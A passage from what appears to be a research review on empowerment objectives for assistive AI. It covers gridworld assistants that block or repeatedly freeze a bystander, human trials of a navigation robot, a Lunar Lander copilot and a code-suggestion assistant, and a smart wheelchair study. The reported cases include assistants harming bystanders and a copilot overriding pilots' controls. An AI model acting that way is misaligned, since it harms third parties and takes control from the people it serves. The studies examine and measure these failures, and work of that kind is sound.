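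Myers and colleagues assume that the assistant serves one person, but point out that designers must decide whom to empower. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adds a bystander whom the assistant has no instruction to help. In one of the paper's first grids, the assistant improved the user's position by blocking a hallway with a box, which cut off the bystander. This happened under four objectives, including Du and colleagues' proxy.

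A revised version of the study uses 400 randomly generated grids, each five cells by five. The user and bystander have separate rewards, so one can succeed without the other failing. Yang and colleagues estimate a person's empowerment as the mutual information between their next move and their position three steps later, with everyone otherwise moving at random. An assistant *disempowers* the bystander if the bystander has less empowerment over a run than they would with an assistant that acts at random.

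The rates below come from 100 grids per row. Each has a standard error of two to five percentage points.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, empowerment objective | Bystander disempowered, goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push blocks next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull blocks next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any block, without a body on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any block and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

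The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows. Both assistants faced the same layouts, so those differences must come from what the assistants learned to do. Despite its name, the "goal inference" assistant has the advantage of being given the user's goal in its observations. Its high rates show that helping only the user can harm other people, even when the assistant knows the user's goal.

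Any loss of empowerment counts as disempowerment, however small, so an assistant that helped the bystander as often as it harmed them would score about 50%. Most of the empowerment rates are below that. They show that harm to the bystander is common, but not that empowering one person usually harms another. The individual runs show how the harm happens.

An assistant that can push blocks but not pull them sometimes pushes them towards the bystander's goal and then stands on that goal for the rest of the run. This happened under the empowerment objective but not under goal inference, presumably because an assistant working towards a specific goal has less reason to stay in one place. An assistant that can also pull sometimes gathers blocks into a narrow gap and stands in it, although this varied between training runs. Both behaviours are inconsiderate, and they arise because the assistant's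 calculations include only the user's freedom.

The assistant without a body cannot physically block anyone, and under the empowerment objective its rate fell from 56% to 31%. Yang and colleagues suggest that it has more ways to help the user, so it is less likely to harm the bystander by accident. It can still do harm by failing to act, as in one layout where the bystander starts trapped in a corner and the assistant leaves them there. Goal inference made this worse, because the user's goal was never in that corner. Empowerment gives the assistant some reason to open the corner, since the user might go there.

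The largest difference appears when the assistant can freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. An assistant using goal inference does so repeatedly whenever the bystander tries to move near the user. Yang and colleagues think it treats the bystander's movements as interference with the user's progress. They think an assistant using empowerment has less incentive to freeze the bystander because its empowerment estimate already assumes that the bystander moves at random. This hypothesis depends on how the estimate handles a freeze. A motionless bystander makes the results of the user's steps more predictable, which normally raises empowerment, so an estimate that took this into account might encourage freezing.

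### Counting both people

The obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's. SCR similarly counts everyone nearby, but it has no user whose interests it must put first. Yang and colleagues tested an equally weighted sum on 110 other layouts, in which each person had to collect a key before reaching their goal. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, a much higher rate than on the random grids, so the effect depends heavily on the layout. In those 106 layouts, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander collected more reward and the user less.

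Equal weights are a choice about whose interests count, and Yang and colleagues do not claim that they are the right one. A sum also ignores how the total is divided. It gives the same score to a user with 3 bits and a bystander with 1 as to two people with 2 bits each. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a formula that favours the person with less:

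P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Here I is each person's power, and ξ is a positive parameter that the designer sets. They calculate power from the goals the person could reach instead of from channel capacity. With ξ = 1, the unequal pair scores 0.68 and the equal pair scores 1. If the bystander's power fell from 2 bits to 0.5, no increase in the user's power could make up for it, because the total cannot exceed the weaker person's power. This objective would strongly discourage an assistant from parking on a bystander's goal. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms and work out its consequences in simplified situations, but they leave empirical tests to a companion paper.

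## Tests with human participants

The studies of SCR and the Lunar Lander copilot each added a test with people to their simulations. Unlike simulated pedestrians and pilots, people can report that a robot was rude or that they lost control of the craft. Both tests took place on a screen, with no physical robot.

| | Navigation | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 20 |
| Task | Steer one simulated pedestrian across the robot's path | Land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot |
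| Comparison | SCR, SARL and the invisible-robot baseline | Copilots trained with and without the empowerment bonus |
| Measures | One rating of social performance, from 1 to 10 | Successful landings and a survey |
| Main result | SCR had the highest ratings | Landings rose from 17% to 33% with the bonus |

### Crossing the robot's path

In the navigation test, the robot and the participant's pedestrian started at 90 degrees to each other, and both had to cross the centre to reach their goals. The run stopped when the pedestrian arrived, and the participant then rated the robot. SCR scored highest. SARL and the invisible-robot baseline had almost the same median, but the baseline's ratings were more spread out.

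That near tie is odd if people were rating only how readily the robot gave way. Van der Heiden and colleagues report that SARL went directly to its goal, whereas the baseline robot began moving away before the person had started. Participants may have wanted a robot that responded to what they did rather than one that retreated too early. The baseline's ratings varied widely, which suggests that participants disagreed about it.

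The statistics leave the study's design unclear. Van der Heiden and colleagues describe a repeated-measures analysis of variance, in which every participant rates every robot, and report F(2,27) = 13.485 with p below .01. The numbers in brackets are degrees of freedom, which depend on how many people rated how many robots. They would be 2 and 58 if 30 people had each rated all three robots, whereas 2 and 27 fit three separate groups of ten. An F of 13.485 would be significant under either design, with p below 0.0001. But with separate groups, each person would have seen only one robot and had nothing to compare it with, and a few lenient raters in one group could have noticeably raised that robot's score.

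The paper reports no pairwise tests, so the analysis shows that the three robots' ratings differed, but not that SCR beat each rival by more than chance would explain. SCR is the likely source of the difference, because it had the top score and the other two had similar medians. The reason for SCR's score is less clear, because one overall rating cannot separate politeness from smooth movement or predictability. The run also ended when the participant arrived, so a robot could stand aside for any length of time without the participant seeing how much this delayed it.

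### Landing with a copilot

The Lunar Lander study has a clearer design. Its 20 participants, aged 21 to 49, practised for 25 episodes. They then flew 50 episodes with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. Du and colleagues counterbalanced the order so that improvement at the game would not favour either copilot. Both copilots had trained for 500 episodes with the simulated laggy pilot, and they continued training while the person flew.

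The average success rate was 17% without the empowerment bonus and 33% with it (standard deviations of 9 and 7 points, p < 0.0001), or about eight more landings in 50 attempts for a typical participant. The simulations had not predicted this very well. In them, the bonus helped every simulated pilot except the laggy one, with which both copilots had trained.

In the published reviews of the paper by Du and colleagues, one reviewer doubted that the copilots learned anything from 50 episodes with a person after 500 with a program. Comparing them with copilots that stopped learning after the first 500 episodes would have settled this. Without that comparison, the study shows that the bonus helped people land, but not that the copilots adapted to each person.

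The same reviewer objected that the experiment tested the proxy, not empowerment itself. Du and colleagues defended the proxy in a reply published with the reviews by NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper. They gave a simpler example, a swinging pendulum, in which the proxy and true empowerment both peak when the pendulum is upright. They wanted the proxy to capture relative changes in empowerment, not exact values. They did not compare the two measures in Lunar Lander.

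Participants also rated seven statements about each copilot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Because one of the seven comparisons might look significant by chance, Du and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons.

| Statement about the copilot | With bonus | Without bonus | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.007 |
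| Increased my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.21 |
| Left me sufficient control of the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.175 |
| Often overrode useful controls | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.371 |
| Provided too much assistance | 3.15 | 3.95 | 0.84 |
| Did not provide enough assistance | 3 | 3.45 | 0.98 |
| Improved over time | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.672 |

Only the first difference is significant after correction. People landed almost twice as often with the bonus, but the study did not establish that they felt more in control. They may well have, since all seven averages favour the bonus, the uncorrected p-value for sufficient control was 0.025, and 20 people is a small sample for detecting such a difference. Even with the bonus, participants still tended to agree that this copilot overrode useful controls, with an average rating above the neutral 4.

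In their comments, participants said that the copilot with the bonus kept the craft steadier and slower but left them less control of the left and right thrusters, which most could work with. They said the other copilot steadied the craft less consistently and sometimes took over and flew away from the goal. When asked whether they preferred the copilot with the bonus and succeeded more with it, participants gave an average rating of 4.9. The most common rating was 7, but the standard deviation was 2, so some participants were clearly less enthusiastic.

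### Measured control and felt control

The way Du and colleagues calculated the bonus may explain why success rose more clearly than the sense of control. Their proxy, based on ten random rollouts from each state, measures where the craft could go, regardless of who chooses the commands. If the copilot replaced every left or right command with its own choice, the craft could still go either way, which is worth 1 bit, but the pilot's empowerment over its direction would be zero. The bonus would not reflect that loss. Only the landing reward gives the copilot a reason to take the pilot's commands into account.

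When a person steers alone, empowerment and the experience of control seem to match more closely. Trendafilov and Murray-Smith (2013), in *Information-theoretic characterization of uncertainty in manual control*, asked 12 people to keep a car on a randomly moving road in a phone game. The car could move left, move right or stay put, which gave the player 1.58 bits of empowerment when the controls worked perfectly. Random jolts to the car's position reduced this to 0.49 bits, and jolts combined with a delay of about 0.3 seconds reduced it to 0.06 bits. Each player spent two minutes in each condition.

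As empowerment fell, average frustration and time off the road rose, and players rated their own performance lower. Nine of the 12 liked the undisturbed game best, and nobody preferred the version with the delay. Salge and Polani cite this study as evidence that people associate low empowerment with frustration and perform better when they have more empowerment.

However, noise and delay make steering harder whether or not empowerment matters to players. A stricter test would remove some of the player's options while leaving the controls precise. The players' dislikes also did not exactly match the differences in empowerment. Four players liked the middle condition least, although the delayed condition gave them far less empowerment. Trendafilov and Murray-Smith describe the middle condition's display as more erratic and stressful. Performance in the two disturbed conditions was similar,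 even though players felt much less certain of the car's position with the delay.

Once a program shares the steering, better performance can come with a weaker *sense of agency*, the feeling that one's own actions cause what happens. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, tested this with 24 people and a physical robot arm. Participants used a joystick to guide the gripper towards an object, and the program blended their command with its own:

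executed command = α × program's command + (1 − α) × person's command

The program was given the target and steered straight toward it. At α = 0 the person steered alone. At α = 1 the program chose the direction, although the arm still moved only while the person used the joystick. As α rose, the gripper took a shorter path, but people agreed less that they were controlling the arm or that it followed their commands. Across 120 trials, people tended to report more agency when the path was longer, with a correlation of 0.52. Because α affects both, this correlation does not show that feeling in control makes people steer less efficiently.

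Collier and colleagues also measured the angle between the direction the person commanded and the direction the arm moved. Participants rated their agency lower when the angle was larger. The researchers propose that a robot could track this angle during a task to help preserve the person's sense of agency. A similar measure in Lunar Lander would have detected the loss of sideways control that the empowerment bonus missed.

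Some assistants are designed to protect that feeling by helping only where the person has little to decide. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to a program that suggests code while someone types. They reasoned that predictable text gives the programmer little influence over what follows, so they trained the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

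In a test with 18 people, 14 said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more than a version without its special training, whose suggestions had a fixed length limit. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.03. People accepted 8.1% of the empowerment assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the other's. But the empowerment assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and they were about half as long. People might have liked any assistant that made fewer, shorter suggestions, whatever rule it used to decide when to stop.

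The closest physical test of selective help used a powered wheelchair, which participants pushed from behind. *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human–Robot Interaction* (Kille, Panchea and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 18 of the 21 people recruited, because logging faults spoiled the rest. Each person first pushed the chair from one doorway to another 15 times without assistance, which gave the program their average path. In the two assisted modes, the program steered the chair towards this path while the person supplied all the forward motion. One mode, conventional assistance, corrected the steering equally along the whole route. The other helped fully near the two ends, where accuracy mattered, and faded to nothing at the midpoint, which preserved the natural variation in people's paths.

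| | No assistance | Conventional | Variation-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency (1 to 7) | 5.69 | 4.81 | 5.48 |
| Greatest variance along the path (m²) | 0.049 | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| Error near the end point (cm) | 1.84 | 1.67 | 1.75 |
| Perceived usefulness (1 to 7) | 4.67 | 5.08 | 5.33 |

The clearest advantage of preserving variation was that participants felt more in control, and the difference in agency between the two assisted modes was significant (p = 0.013). Some participants said conventional assistance made the chair move as if it were slightly constrained on rails. Perceived usefulness did not differ significantly between the two assisted modes. End-point error did not differ significantly between modes either, and the averages were within two millimetres of each other.

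The variation-preserving mode also gave less help overall, and that alone might explain its higher agency score. Kille and colleagues could have checked this with a third mode that gave weaker help along the whole route. Their participants were all in their twenties or thirties and walked behind the chair, so the results may not carry over to people who ride in the chair and depend on it.

The wheelchair did not optimize empowerment, and a chair that did might behave differently. Kille and colleagues treat much of the natural variation in movement as random. Exact empowerment does not reward random variation, so a chair that maximized exact empowerment might smooth out some of the wobble that the variation-preserving mode left alone. The proxy from the Lunar Lander study would reward the wobble. Another reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues asked what the proxy would do in a wheelchair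 at a busy street, where it could score jaywalking above using the pedestrian crossing because jaywalking has more possible outcomes.
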